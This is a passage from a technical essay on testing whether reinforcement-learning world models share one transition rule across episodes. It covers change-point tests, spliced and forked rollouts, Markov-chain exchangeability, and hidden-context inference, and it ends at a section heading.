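where the average runs over the recorded states and actions. The square root gives less weight to candidates near either end, where one of the two estimates rests on little data, and the test skips the candidates closest to the ends altogether. This is a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) statistic that statisticians have long used to find change points. To determine how large the statistic could become by chance, the procedure multiplies the estimated errors by random normal numbers, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times.

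Li and colleagues prove that if the transition rule and the reward are both constant, the optimal Q-function is constant too. A detected change in the Q-function is therefore evidence that at least one of them changed, but it doesn't show which. A constant Q-function also doesn't imply a constant transition rule. Suppose a robot earns a reward for pressing a button while a block lies beside it. If the table under the block becomes slippery, the transition rule changes but the value of every action stays the same. A test for changes in the Q-function would miss this, although a world model learned before the change would now mispredict how the block moves.

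The test also assumes that all the trajectories are independent copies of one process, so it checks for change over time, not for differences between episodes. On the cart recordings, the estimates before and after any step would agree, so the test would detect no change.

The choice of what to compare also matters because a change in the behaviour policy can shift the distribution of states even when the rule stays constant. ODCP, an earlier change-point method, tests for changes in the overall distribution of states and rewards, and Li and colleagues point out that it may react to a policy change. An analyst who trusted the alarm could then throw away good data.

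In the Intern Health Study, the researchers randomised messages weekly, giving each doctor a one in four chance of an activity message, so premise 2 holds by design. Li and colleagues used the first 22 weeks to find change points and learn when to send messages, and the last four to estimate how well the learned policies would perform. They analysed three specialties separately because doctors with similar schedules are more likely to change at the same time.

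For 141 doctors in emergency medicine, the test found a change, and a policy learned only from data recorded after the change scored about 130 to 170 more steps a day than one learned from all the data, a gain of roughly 2%. In family practice the test found no change, so the two methods used the same data. In pediatrics it found a change, but using only the later data lowered the estimate by about 40 to 112 steps a day. No doctor followed the learned policies, so these figures are all estimates from recorded behaviour.

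The pediatrics result illustrates the risk of discarding data too readily. The pattern of p-values suggested two change points, with the doctors responding after the second much as they had before the first. The method kept only the last six weeks, so it discarded earlier weeks that resembled the present. Pooling across a real change biases estimates, but a small sample makes them noisy, and here the noise seems to have done more harm than the bias would have.

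For a world model, a test of the transition rule itself would be more relevant. Wang, Shi and Wu (2023) developed one in *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making*. Their test models the transitions and rewards directly and is designed to tolerate some errors in those models. They report high power even when the state has many dimensions. The test also requires some homogeneity among the trajectories.

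Hu and colleagues drop that requirement by looking jointly for changes over time and differences between subjects. Their method starts with a guess at when each subject's dynamics last changed. It then alternates between grouping subjects whose recent data fit the same transition model and looking for each group's latest change point. To find a change point, it checks whether separate models before and after a candidate point fit much better than a single model. It repeats this process with different starting guesses and numbers of groups, and keeps the result with the best fit after a penalty for extra groups. A learner can then pool the data within each group since its last change.

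They tried it on simulated subjects whose state followed

sₜ = ±0.5 · sₜ₋₁ · aₜ₋₁ + noise

over 50 steps. For half of the subjects, the sign switched from minus to plus at step 35. For the rest, it switched from plus to minus at step 15. One coefficient fitted to all of these data would come out at roughly −0.2, which was never true of anybody. When the simulation continued with further changes, policies learned with the method earned nearly as much as policies that had the true groups and change points. Policies that ignored the groups, the changes, or both earned significantly less.

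In another simulation, the two groups had different transition rules but the same best policy. Pooling everything worked best because it used the most data. Pooled predictions can still be wrong when the best policy is shared, as with the heavy and light blocks that need the same push.

In Hu and colleagues' theory, the smallest change the method can reliably detect shrinks roughly as 1/√(NT) for N subjects with T steps each, compared with 1/√T for one subject. With a hundred subjects who change together, it can detect a change about a tenth as large as it could with one. Sorting subjects into groups is harder because the difference between groups must be well above 1/√T however many subjects there are. If T stays fixed, some subjects will generally remain in the wrong group. Many short episodes may therefore be enough to show that several rules exist, but not to identify which rule a given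 episode followed.

Differences between episodes can also develop over time, as when a robot's gears wear down over months of recording. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) tests whether the response to a given context and treatment depends on time. It allows an entire episode to count as one time step, with its sequence of actions as a single treatment, so the test can check for drift between episodes even if the rule is constant within each.

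Other methods monitor data as they arrive. Some look for a rise in a value function's errors, which *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) describes as indirect evidence of changing dynamics. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an alarm as a reason for caution about earlier experience, and deciding how to adapt as a separate step. *DARLING* (2026) runs separate detectors on rewards and transitions, and has the agent take a random action at regular intervals to supply the detectors with data. Random actions also help with premise 2, because an action chosen at random carries no information about hidden causes.

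Some changes in dynamics can be detected only by active probing. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study such changes, which they call dormant. Suppose a robot arm's wrist motor has lost half its strength, but the current policy moves only the shoulder. The recordings then have the same probability distribution as those from a healthy arm, so no statistical test can distinguish the two, however many episodes are recorded. A world model trained on the earlier recordings will keep predicting accurately until a planner moves the wrist.

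The remedy is a set of short test movements, each exercising one part of the machine. The procedure subtracts the response that a healthy machine would give and checks whether the remainder resembles the known signature of a fault in that part. The size of the remainder helps estimate how much strength is left. A few of these movements can reveal what months of ordinary recordings could not, because they produce combinations of state and action that the old policy never tried.

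## How recombined rollouts test the assumption

A developer can also test the four premises by giving the model combinations of history and action that no episode contains and comparing its predictions with what really happens. Rollouts under the recorded actions are too easy a test, and Feng and Ao (2026) explain why for cars in *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene*. If the driver's plan is a function of the history, a model that ignores the plan it is given and infers it from the history can match every prediction of a model that uses it. Real driving comes close to this, since past speed accounts for 90% of the variance in speed over the next 2.4 seconds in the KITTI collection of recorded drives.

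### Three ways to recombine episodes

To *splice* two trajectories, the tester finds a moment in each where the states match, then gives the model the history of one episode up to that moment and the actions that came next in the other. For example, the block might lie at the left edge of the table in both run 12 and run 30, just before the operator in run 30 pushes it hard. The model predicts the result of that push from the history of run 12, and the tester compares the prediction with what happened in run 30. If both runs follow the same rule and the states match completely, the continuation of run 30 could also have followed the history of run 12, so the tester can use it as the reference.

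Splices of several steps can bias the test because operators choose actions based on what they see. Suppose a push fails to move the block half the time, and the operator pushes again only after a failure. Every recording of two pushes in a row then begins with a failed push, but a correct rollout of two planned pushes should begin with one only half the time. The tester can avoid this mismatch by scoring one step at a time, with the recorded observations as input, or by using episodes whose actions were fixed in advance.

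An *action transplant* keeps the history of one episode and takes the next actions from another, regardless of the other episode's state. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) does this in a simulator of soft two-dimensional objects. At each step of 200 test episodes, it copies the simulator's full state, including the position, velocity and stiffness of every particle. One copy receives the recorded action, and another receives the action from a different episode at the same time step. The substitute action continues until the recorded command was due to change, and then the recorded actions resume. Because the substitutes come from the same time step, the overall mix of actions at that step stays the same and only their pairing with states changes. The recordings don't contain outcomes for the new pairings, so a transplant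 needs a reference outcome from another source.

Testers can also choose *rare combinations* of familiar parts. They list the parts of the state, such as the positions of the arm and the block, and note which values of each part and of the action occur in training. They then design a task in which every value is familiar but many combinations are rare, check both properties against the training data, and run the task in the same environment. For example, *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) takes a model trained on pushing a block and tests it on steering around the block. Because the environment's rule stays the same, this design mainly tests premise 3, on coverage. In a splice at a well-visited state, the state and action are both familiar, so a failure is more likely to mean that the two episodes followed different rules.

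### What reordering and splicing can show

Leaving actions aside for now, *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) establishes exactly what one can learn by rearranging a sequence of states when the set of states is countable. It compares sequences that have the same starting state and the same *transition counts*, meaning the same number of moves from i to j for every pair of states i and j. A process is partially exchangeable if any two such sequences are equally likely. The theorem states that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is partially exchangeable.

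A process is recurrent if it is certain to return to its starting state infinitely often. In a mixture of Markov chains, each episode follows one randomly drawn transition rule throughout. The rule may differ between episodes, as it does for the empty and loaded carts.

One direction of the theorem takes a single line to prove. If an episode starts at x₀ and follows a fixed rule Q, its probability is

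P(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ | Q) = Π Q(i → j)^nᵢⱼ

where the product runs over all pairs of states and nᵢⱼ counts the moves from i to j. The order of the moves does not appear on the right, so sequences with the same start and counts are equally likely under every Q, and therefore also under any mixture of them. The other direction is harder. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* gives the theorem in a fuller form, in which the observed share of each kind of move settles down to a limit as the episode goes on, and the process is a Markov chain with those limits as its transition probabilities.

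The sequences A B A C A and A C A B A both start at A and contain the same four moves: A to B, B to A, A to C and C to A. The table gives the probability of every possible five-letter episode in three sets of recordings.

| | A B A B A | A B A C A | A C A B A | A C A C A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared rule:** from A, go to B or C with equal probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Two kinds of episode:** half always go to B and back, half always to C and back | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
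| **Rule that changes midway:** every episode goes first to B, then to C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In all three sets, half of the moves from A go to B and half go to C. A pooled model that receives only the current letter therefore learns the same transition probabilities from each set, and it gives A B A C A a probability of 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/4. That is correct for the shared rule, but when there are two kinds of episode, neither kind can produce the sequence.

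Reordering an episode amounts to comparing the two middle columns. The columns differ when the rule changes midway through an episode, but they match when there are two kinds of episode, because both sequences are then impossible. Reordering therefore tests whether each episode follows one fixed rule, but it cannot show whether all episodes follow the same one.

Splicing recorded episodes can reveal that they do not share a transition rule. Under a shared rule, the future depends only on the present letter, so sequences spliced at their third letter should be distributed like the originals. Joining the first three letters of A B A B A to the last two of A C A C A gives A B A C A. With these two kinds of episode, a quarter of random splices produce this sequence, which never occurs in the recordings. When the rule instead changes midway through each episode, splices at the third letter cannot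 detect the change, because every episode has the same first half and the same second half. The tester has to join different time steps, for example by attaching the ending C A to the opening A. This gives A C A, an opening that no recorded episode has.

### Exact tests for short recordings

These comparisons work as statistical tests even when the transition probabilities are unknown. Cowan credits Whittle (1955) with a formula for the number of sequences that have a given start and given transition counts, and with showing that a Markov chain makes each of them equally likely. An analyst can therefore compute any statistic on a recorded episode and check whether its value is unusual compared with random reorderings that have the same start and counts. *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) develops such tests for single and multiple sequences.

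Suppose there are 20 recordings, ten of A B A B A and ten of A C A C A. If all 20 episodes share a rule, every way of distributing their 20 visits to B and 20 visits to C is equally likely. There are about 138 billion ways, and in only 184,756 of them does each episode visit only B or only C. The chance of this is about 1 in 746,000, so the analyst can reject the shared rule with confidence. With only one recording of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 3.

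The theorem does not apply to a motor that always works for exactly three steps and then stays broken, because the motor never returns to working order. No other sequence has the same start and transition counts, so the process is partially exchangeable. But it is not a mixture of fixed rules, because any fixed rule that allows the motor to break after its third step also allows it to break after its first. Many robot episodes also include changes that are never reversed, such as a block falling off the table. For these episodes, failing a reordering test is still evidence against a fixed rule, but passing is only weak evidence for one.

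Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues, in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, give a condition that is stronger in general but equivalent for recurrent processes. For each state, they list the states that followed the first visit to it, the second visit, and so on. The process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if shuffling the entries within each list leaves the probabilities unchanged.

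Shuffling these lists to reorder a short recording can leave some of its moves unused. In A A B, the list for A is "A, B". If that list is reversed, the process goes straight to B, where the recording has no further moves, and the move from A to A is never used. *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) provides an algorithm that avoids this by sampling uniformly from the sequences that match the recorded counts exactly.

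### Including the actions

The theorem has no place for actions, and ignoring them can make a shared rule look like two. Suppose the action "left" always takes an agent from A to B and "right" always takes it from A to C. One operator always chooses left and another always chooses right. Their recordings contain only A B A B A and A C A C A, just like the recordings from two kinds of episode, but here a planner can easily produce A B A C A by going left and then right. Nam and colleagues write the chain of states that an observer sees as

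T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) da

which depends on the behaviour policy π as well as on the transition rule T. A difference between two chains of states may therefore come from the operators alone.

The remedy is to treat each state together with its action as one item, x = (s, a). If the policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, these pairs form a Markov chain of their own, with transition probabilities

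P(s′, a′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s′)

Diaconis and Freedman's theorem then applies to sequences of pairs. The condition on the policy is necessary because the formula still contains π. An operator who improves during an episode would make the reordering test fail even if the table never changed. Drawing actions at random with the same known probabilities at every step removes this problem, since the policy then contributes the same factor to any two sequences that contain the same actions.

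### Where the true outcome comes from

A splice can use the second episode's recording as its reference. The other designs require finding out what the untried actions would have done, and the methods for this differ in how much they hold fixed.

A *simulator fork* is the most exact method. The tester saves the simulator's full state, runs one action sequence, restores the state and runs another. The saved state has to include anything that affects the result. *MA-WAM* (2026), which tests a planner for several agents, also restores the counters that track how far the episode has run. It uses forks only in the two families of environments that allow exact restoration. For driving models, *BranchDrive* (2026) points out that forking also avoids having to treat another generative model's output as the truth.

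Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, show what a fork makes it possible to measure. Near a given state s, they write the outcome of action a as

y = u(s) + B·a + ε

where u(s) is what the state contributes, B is the effect of the action and ε is what remains. Subtracting the outcomes of two actions from the same state gives

y − y′ = B·(a − a′) + (ε − ε′)

and u(s) has disappeared. The tester can compare this difference, the true response to the change of action, with the difference between the model's two predictions. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) turns the comparison into a score that is 0 if every predicted response is exact, 1 if the model ignores the change, and above 1 if its predictions are worse than that. Large true responses count for more. A response score should accompany an ordinary error measure, because a model that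 places both outcomes 10 centimetres too far to the right gets the difference exactly right. As Wu and colleagues note, such a shift can still make a planner prefer the wrong action.

The tester must also decide whether to repeat the random noise. *WhatIf* (2026) gives an example with a disturbance U, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. In one world, both actions lead to the outcome U. In the other, the first action leads to U and the second to −U. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, so the tester must reuse the noise across forks to tell the worlds apart. Recordings can't distinguish them because, as *Counterfactual World Models* observes, they never contain two actions under the same disturbance. Fresh noise is enough to test for a shared rule, because premise 1 allows it. The tester can run each fork many times and compare the spread of outcomes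 with the model's probabilities. Lasting conditions such as the cart's load must stay as they were.

Forks can also separate the effect of an action from that of other events. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) runs the same world three times in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first run, the car drives as it originally did and an event occurs, such as the car ahead braking. In the second, the car stays on the same path but speeds up, slows down or stops, and everything else replays identically. The third run repeats the car's new motion but leaves out the event. Comparing the second and third runs shows how the event changes what the car sees under the new motion.

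On real hardware, *re-execution* replaces the fork. Researchers can put the block back and run the other actions on the same arm, but the block will lie slightly differently and the battery will hold less charge. Repeating the original actions as well shows how much of the difference in outcome comes from imperfect resets. Researchers must also measure the result without a simulator's access to the true state. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, suggest approximating that state with object trackers, touch signals and checks of whether the task succeeded. A public road cannot be reset, and the closest equivalent that Feng and Ao cite is Para-Lane, which aligns separate real drives along parallel lanes.

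For a moving camera, a tester can often obtain the reference by *re-rendering* the recorded future from another position. In *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Bae and Kim (2026) use three-dimensional grids that record what occupies each small cube of space around a car. They alter the car's speed or the curve of its path, discard undrivable paths, and shift the recorded grids to where the car would have been. From 150 scenes they get 450 test cases at each of three levels of familiarity, measured by the new path's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data. The most unusual paths are further from their neighbours than 99% of the training paths are from theirs.

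Feng and Ao use references that need even less processing. At step 24, a car driving at half the recorded speed is where the recorded car was at step 12, so the image and laser measurements from step 12 show what it would see there, except for moving objects. For a small sideways shift, they use the right-hand camera of a stereo pair, which records the view from 0.54 metres to the right at the same instant and so captures moving objects correctly too.

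Re-rendering assumes the rest of the world would have behaved the same way. If a car brakes, the driver behind it will brake too, but in the shifted recording that driver keeps driving as before. Such a reference can test whether a model handles the car's own motion correctly, but not whether it has learned how other drivers respond.

If no true outcome is available, the tester can change the action and measure how much the prediction changes. This *sensitivity* can expose a model that ignores its action input, but a large change may be in the wrong direction, and a small one is correct when the action has little effect. The tester can sometimes use common sense to work out part of the true outcome, such as that a robot should not be able to pick anything up if its gripper never closes. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) reruns 133 robot episodes under this condition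 and uses an AI judge to count how often the generated video still shows the robot picking something up.

Driving researchers often check whether the camera in a generated video follows the commanded path. *Orbis 2* (2026) describes a version of this test that changes steering to half or one and a half times its recorded strength. Because the path estimated from the video has no reliable scale, the procedure stretches or shrinks it to fit the command before measuring the error. Feng and Ao show that this rescaling can hide how fully a video follows a commanded change in speed. They built real videos that carry out a known fraction of the change. As the videos followed the command more fully, the error without rescaling fell from 4.6 metres to 0.5, but the rescaled error did not fall.

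### Finding the cause of a failed prediction

Even with a perfect reference, a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of the four premises is false. To find out which, the tester has to change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The images do not show the effect of the action | Compare the true images after each action | The images are identical |
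| The encoder misreads the images | Train a predictor on the true state instead | The error disappears |
| A hidden quantity differs between the episodes | Fork both episodes at the same visible state and run the same actions in each | The true outcomes differ by more than the noise |
| Something hidden influenced the recorded actions | Record new data with randomised actions and retrain | The error disappears |
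| The training data lack the combination | Add measured outcomes for that combination and retrain | The error disappears |
| Errors build up over the rollout | Roll out the recorded actions for the same number of steps | The error is about as large |

It makes sense to begin with controls that don't involve the model. In Subramanian's simulator, the recorded and substituted actions produced identical images in 41.5% of one-step pairs, although the particles had moved. No model could have learned from the images to distinguish those outcomes. Forking both episodes is the most direct test of a shared rule because it compares the environment with itself.

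Wu and colleagues make precise why randomised actions help. Only departures from the operator's usual action in a given state provide information about the action's own effect, and in a linear model that information grows with the sum of their squares. If the operator always pushes with one unit of force at the left edge and two units in the middle, the data can't separate the effect of a stronger push from the effect of position, however many episodes there are. But randomised actions also produce new combinations of state and action, so an improvement after retraining may come from better coverage instead. To separate these two explanations, the tester can compare data sets that contain the same combinations equally often, one with actions chosen at random and the other with actions chosen by the operators.

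Different causes can also produce the same result in some controls. The earlier cart model receives only the position and predicts 1.5 metres per push. If a tester transplants ten pushes into an episode with a loaded cart, the model predicts 15 metres, but the cart moves only 10 in the fork. Rolling out ten recorded pushes in the same episode gives the same 5-metre error, which rules out recombination as the cause. The cause is the load, which affects recorded and transplanted pushes alike, but this result on its own could also suggest that errors build up with every step. Forking an empty and a loaded cart from the same position would reveal the load's effect, as would retraining the model with the load as an input, which removes the error.

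That last control also requires a definition of "true state". If it includes the load, retraining on it corrects both errors in reading the image and the lack of information about the load. To separate these effects, a tester can first supply only what the camera could have shown, such as the cart's position, and then add the load.

### Splices that join different situations

The load can also make the splice invalid. Suppose an empty cart and a loaded cart stand at the 6-metre mark, and the tester attaches the loaded cart's next push to the empty cart's history. From that history of 2 metres per push, a model with memory correctly predicts another 2 metres. But the reference outcome comes from the loaded cart, which moves 1 metre, so the test marks a correct prediction as an error. In Wu and colleagues' equation, the two outcomes come from different starting states, and the difference between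 u(s) and u(s′) remains in the comparison.

For a model that receives only the position, the same splice is fair evidence. The two episodes give that model the same input but continue differently, which is how premise 1 fails. A splice is valid for a given model if the two moments match in everything the model receives. This is harder with long inputs, because two histories of several seconds are hardly ever nearly identical, even when their last frames are. A tester who matches only the last frame may join episodes whose histories justify different predictions. Forks avoid the problem because both continuations start from the same episode, with the same load and the same past.

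## Episodes that differ in ways the model does not see

A block's weight stays the same throughout a run, differs from one run to the next, and does not show in a camera image. When episodes differ in this way, premise 1 can often be repaired. If the block's slide depends on its weight in the same way in every run, one function that takes the weight as an input can describe all the runs. The model has to infer the weight from the history.

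### One rule with a hidden input

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, write the transition rule as

T(s′ | s, a, θ)

where θ is a short list of numbers, such as a mass and a length. Each episode starts with a random draw of θ, which then keeps its value until the episode ends. One of their examples is an agent that swings bats of different lengths. The length doesn't change during a swing, and the agent knows when it has picked up a new bat. Inferring θ is easier than most problems with a hidden state because θ never moves, and every transition in the episode is therefore evidence about the same value.

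*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) also lets the dynamics depend on a hidden constant, called the context. The paper concentrates on a small, known number of contexts. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location and device. If the contexts have unrelated rules, knowing two of the rules does not help a learner guess a third. If the rule is instead a single smooth function of θ, a learner that has pushed blocks of 1 and 3 kilograms can make a reasonable guess about a 2-kilogram block.

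Here, "context" always means a hidden quantity that is fixed within an episode. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the idea with another example, a randomly generated game level. The word has other uses in this literature. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), the learner observes the context before each episode, and in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), a context is what the agent observes at each step.

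### Inferring the context from recent transitions

An ideal predictor starts with the probability of each θ across episodes and updates it after every transition. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) · Π T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, θ)

where the product runs over the transitions in the history h. The formula assumes that the operators did not choose their pushes according to θ.

Suppose a push moves a light block 4 centimetres on average and a heavy one 2, with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Half of the blocks are light. If the first push moves the block 3.5 centimetres, this is about 2.7 times as probable for a light block as for a heavy one, so the probability that the block is light rises from 50% to 73%, and to 95% after three such pushes.

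The predictor uses these probabilities to weight its mixture for the next state. For a longer rollout, it can sample one θ and keep it throughout, whereas the memoryless cart model in effect sampled a new load before every push.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested this approach on a cart that balances a pole. Their method used recordings of seven combinations of pole mass and length to learn how the motion can vary, then estimated the hidden numbers for each test pole from 50 transitions. For changes in the pole's angular velocity, its squared error was about a sixth of that of a single model fitted to all the recordings, and for changes in the cart's velocity it was about a third. The two methods had nearly equal error for changes in position and angle, because those depend only on the current velocities and not on the pole.

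Adding the 50 new transitions to the pooled data hardly changed the pooled model's errors. The model had no input that distinguished the new pole from the old ones, so it treated the new transitions as a little more data about an average pole.

### Learned encoders and specialised heads

Updating a probability for every possible θ is difficult when the dynamics model is a large neural network and nobody knows in advance what θ should contain. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to do the inference:

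1. The program collects the last K transitions, recorded as actions and changes in state.
2. An encoder compresses them into a vector z.
3. The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z.
4. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the prediction error over the next several steps, using the same z for all of them.

The same z is used for several steps, so training favors an encoder that keeps information that stays useful, such as the mass. Lee and colleagues also trained a model to predict the current state from the next one, using the same z. The networks never receive the true mass as a label. In a new episode their parameters stay fixed and only z changes.

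They tested the method on simulated robots whose masses and other properties varied between episodes. The table gives average returns for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with and without the encoder. Both versions plan with an ensemble of probabilistic models.

| Body mass | Without encoder | With encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 4,347 | 8,264 |
| Moderately outside it | 2,020 | 7,087 |
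| Far outside it | 1,422 | 4,662 |

A model given the history may not learn to use it. When Lee and colleagues added past transitions directly to the input of a plain model, its return at moderately unfamiliar masses fell from 1,027 to 761.

*Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) combines the encoder with several prediction heads, which are alternative output layers on a shared network. The motivating example is a four-legged robot with one disabled leg. The same action from the same starting position leads to one of several separate clusters of next positions, depending on which leg is disabled. For each trajectory segment, training updates only the most accurate head and the shared layers, so the heads gradually specialise in different dynamics.

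The segment has to contain more than one transition. When Seo and colleagues selected heads using a single transition, the three heads received nearly the same mix of hopping robots from all five masses. Longer segments separated the masses much better. In a pole swing-up task, one head received 95% of the trajectories with mass 0.25, another received all of those with mass 0.5, and the third received almost all of those with masses 1.5 and 2.5.

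At test time, the planner uses whichever head was most accurate over the last ten transitions. On HalfCheetah, with masses outside the training range, this method scored 19,280, compared with 2,224 for a plain ensemble. The encoder alone did not consistently beat the ensemble. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning about contexts from few training environments. Using more than three heads made HalfCheetah results worse, because similar episodes then went to different heads.

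### Unfamiliar gravity and friction

Prediction errors show more directly than returns whether a model has inferred the context. In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) report these errors for TrajWorld, a transformer that receives up to 20 time steps of sensor readings and actions but no label for the environment. They trained it on 60 versions of a pendulum with gravity between 8 and 12 m/s², then tested it without further training on five versions with gravity between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s². In a second experiment, they varied the friction, mass, damping and inertia of a walking robot.

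| Mean squared error | Pendulum | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last state | 0.0013 | 0.017 |
| TrajWorld without history | 0.000017 | 0.0021 |
| TrajWorld with history | 0.0000029 | 0.00072 |

Giving the model earlier steps cut the error to about a sixth for the pendulum and a third for the robot. The pendulum's current state already includes its angular velocity, so the model did not need earlier steps to work out its speed. They most likely helped because the model could infer the strength of gravity from them.

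Yin and colleagues also trained TrajWorld on more than a million trajectories from 80 environments, then gave it ten steps from an environment it had not been trained on, a cart with two poles. From there, the model predicted two ten-step futures, one with a constant push to the right and one with a constant push to the left. The predicted cart positions separated in the correct directions and closely followed the two true outcomes. A model that ignored the action would have predicted the same future twice. The paper presents the result as plotted curves without error figures, and two constant pushes are about the simplest plans to test. But the test is fair because both futures continue the same history in the same environment.

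In *DWM*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tilted the table in a simulated block-pushing task so that gravity makes the block slide even when the robot does nothing. The small latent model of Maes and colleagues reached the goal in 94% of attempts on a level table and 32% on the tilted one. Adding action-free examples until they made up 30% of the data did not help.

DWM separates the *world effect*, which is how the scene would change under no action, from the *action effect*, which is the rest of the change. During training, an extra output predicts the world effect. One loss penalizes changes in this output when the current action is replaced with one from another example. Another loss discourages overlap between the two effects. After training, the planner uses the original prediction and does not need the extra output. Success on the tilted table rose from 32% to 44%.

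At two gravity settings that did not occur in training, DWM succeeded in 44% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model. Its predicted action effects pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. This is not context inference, because DWM trained at a single gravity and had no examples from which to learn how sliding varies with gravity. Instead, what it had learned about pushes carried over, and frequent replanning could correct some of the errors about sliding. The original model also lost only two percentage points when gravity changed, so most of DWM's advantage already existed at the training gravity.

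### When the same action has different results

Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, study hidden rules in business databases. For example, expediting one order might use up the remaining stock and delay another order. Whether this happens depends on how the company operates, and the database may not record that. They call each combination of database structure, available actions, starting conditions and hidden rules a "world".

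They first generated 200 pairs of worlds that differed only in which hidden mechanism each action triggered. For each pair, they started both worlds from the same database state and took the same action with the same random seed, repeating this for 64 starting states. The resulting changes differed in 65% of the 12,800 comparisons, and only the worlds' different rules could account for this.

Besides the current state and action, the model TabWM receives up to 64 recorded executions from the same world, each consisting of a state, an action and the changes that followed. These come from other episodes in that world, so the model can learn about the context before the current episode has any history, without changing its parameters. The main score, Edit F1, is 1 if the model predicts every change and adds no false ones. A change counts as correct only if the model gives the right operation,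 location and value. Across 512 new worlds, the score rose from 0.016 with no executions to 0.685 with 64.

Zhang and Kasneci used the paired worlds again to test whether more executions help only by showing the model what typical states and changes look like. They shuffled the 64 executions in two ways. The model scored 0.664 with the executions intact, 0.041 when they reassigned the actions so that each change appeared to follow from the wrong action, and 0.006 when they kept the states and actions together but reassigned the consequences. The shuffled data contained the same states, actions and changes as before, so the model had been relying on which action led to which change.

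In the permuted-action-map test, the actions keep their names but trigger different mechanisms. TabWM's score rose from 0.378 with 16 executions to 0.604 with 64, whereas a model that had memorised what each name usually does would keep making the same mistakes. When only the database state was new, the scores were 0.483 and 0.644, so the remapping lowered the score by about 0.10 with 16 executions and 0.04 with 64. The effects of actions also varied between TabWM's training worlds, so it had practice with such changes. The result shows that it can learn a new mapping from examples, provided the mechanisms are familiar.

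### What context inference requires

**The history must contain enough information for the prediction.** For deterministic rules, Zhang and Kasneci define this using every rule that fits all the observed executions. If these rules all give the same result for a new action, the history identifies that result, even if it doesn't identify the rule. For example, gentle pushes might not be enough to determine a block's weight but still be enough to predict the results of more gentle pushes.

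Executions of the action being predicted are usually the most useful evidence. With 16 executions in total, TabWM scored 0.048 when none of them used that action, 0.403 when one did and 0.700 when four did. A simple method that reused the recorded pattern of changes scored only 0.216 with four examples, so TabWM was doing more than copying.

Physical properties also show only under certain conditions. In the simulations of *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), a finger pushes objects that differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness. A gliding object's speed decays as

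|v(t)| = |v(0)| · e^(−γt)

where γ is the drag coefficient. The mass does not appear, so a history of pure gliding reveals the drag and nothing about the mass. The mass affects how much the speed changes when the finger hits the object. Touch readings made it easier to recover the stiffness, and touch combined with readings from the finger's own motion made it easier to recover the mass.

A robot can collect the missing evidence before it plans. In *PhysiCalWorld*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) record a short exploratory interaction in the new scene, encode it once and reuse the result in every rollout. They warn that without this step, predictions tend towards what was typical in the training data and then drift away from the real scene. *IMPULSE* (2026) describes two alternatives. Semigroup-JEPA takes the true physical parameter as an input, so someone has to measure it, and AdaJEPA keeps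 adapting its model during use.

**The context must stay constant long enough for the encoder to estimate it.** If an encoder reads the last ten transitions, six of them still come from firm ground four steps after a robot drives onto ice. A shorter window adapts sooner but gives noisier estimates. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) avoids a fixed window by tracking the probability of each possible number of steps since the dynamics last changed. If a new transition fits the recent ones poorly, a change becomes more likely. The method then matches the robot's current dynamics to a library of known situations and gives the dynamics model the corresponding label.

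Their planner assumes the situation will stay the same throughout each rollout, so it can adapt once the robot is on the ice but won't predict the change when a plan crosses onto it. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) instead treats the context as a variable with its own transition probabilities. A model that learns these probabilities can include possible context changes in its rollouts.

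**The test context must resemble the training contexts.** With the encoder, HalfCheetah's return fell by almost half from familiar masses to the most extreme ones. TrajWorld's test gravities were at most 1.5 m/s² below its training range, so its low errors there don't show how accurate it would be under gravity as weak as the Moon's.

Zhang and Kasneci tested TabWM on four mechanisms that were missing from its training. For one that copies a value from a linked record, 64 executions raised the model's score for finding which entries would change from 0.006 to 0.702, but its score for complete changes reached only 0.089. The model had learned which entries the action would change but not how to calculate their new values.

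### Histories spliced from two contexts

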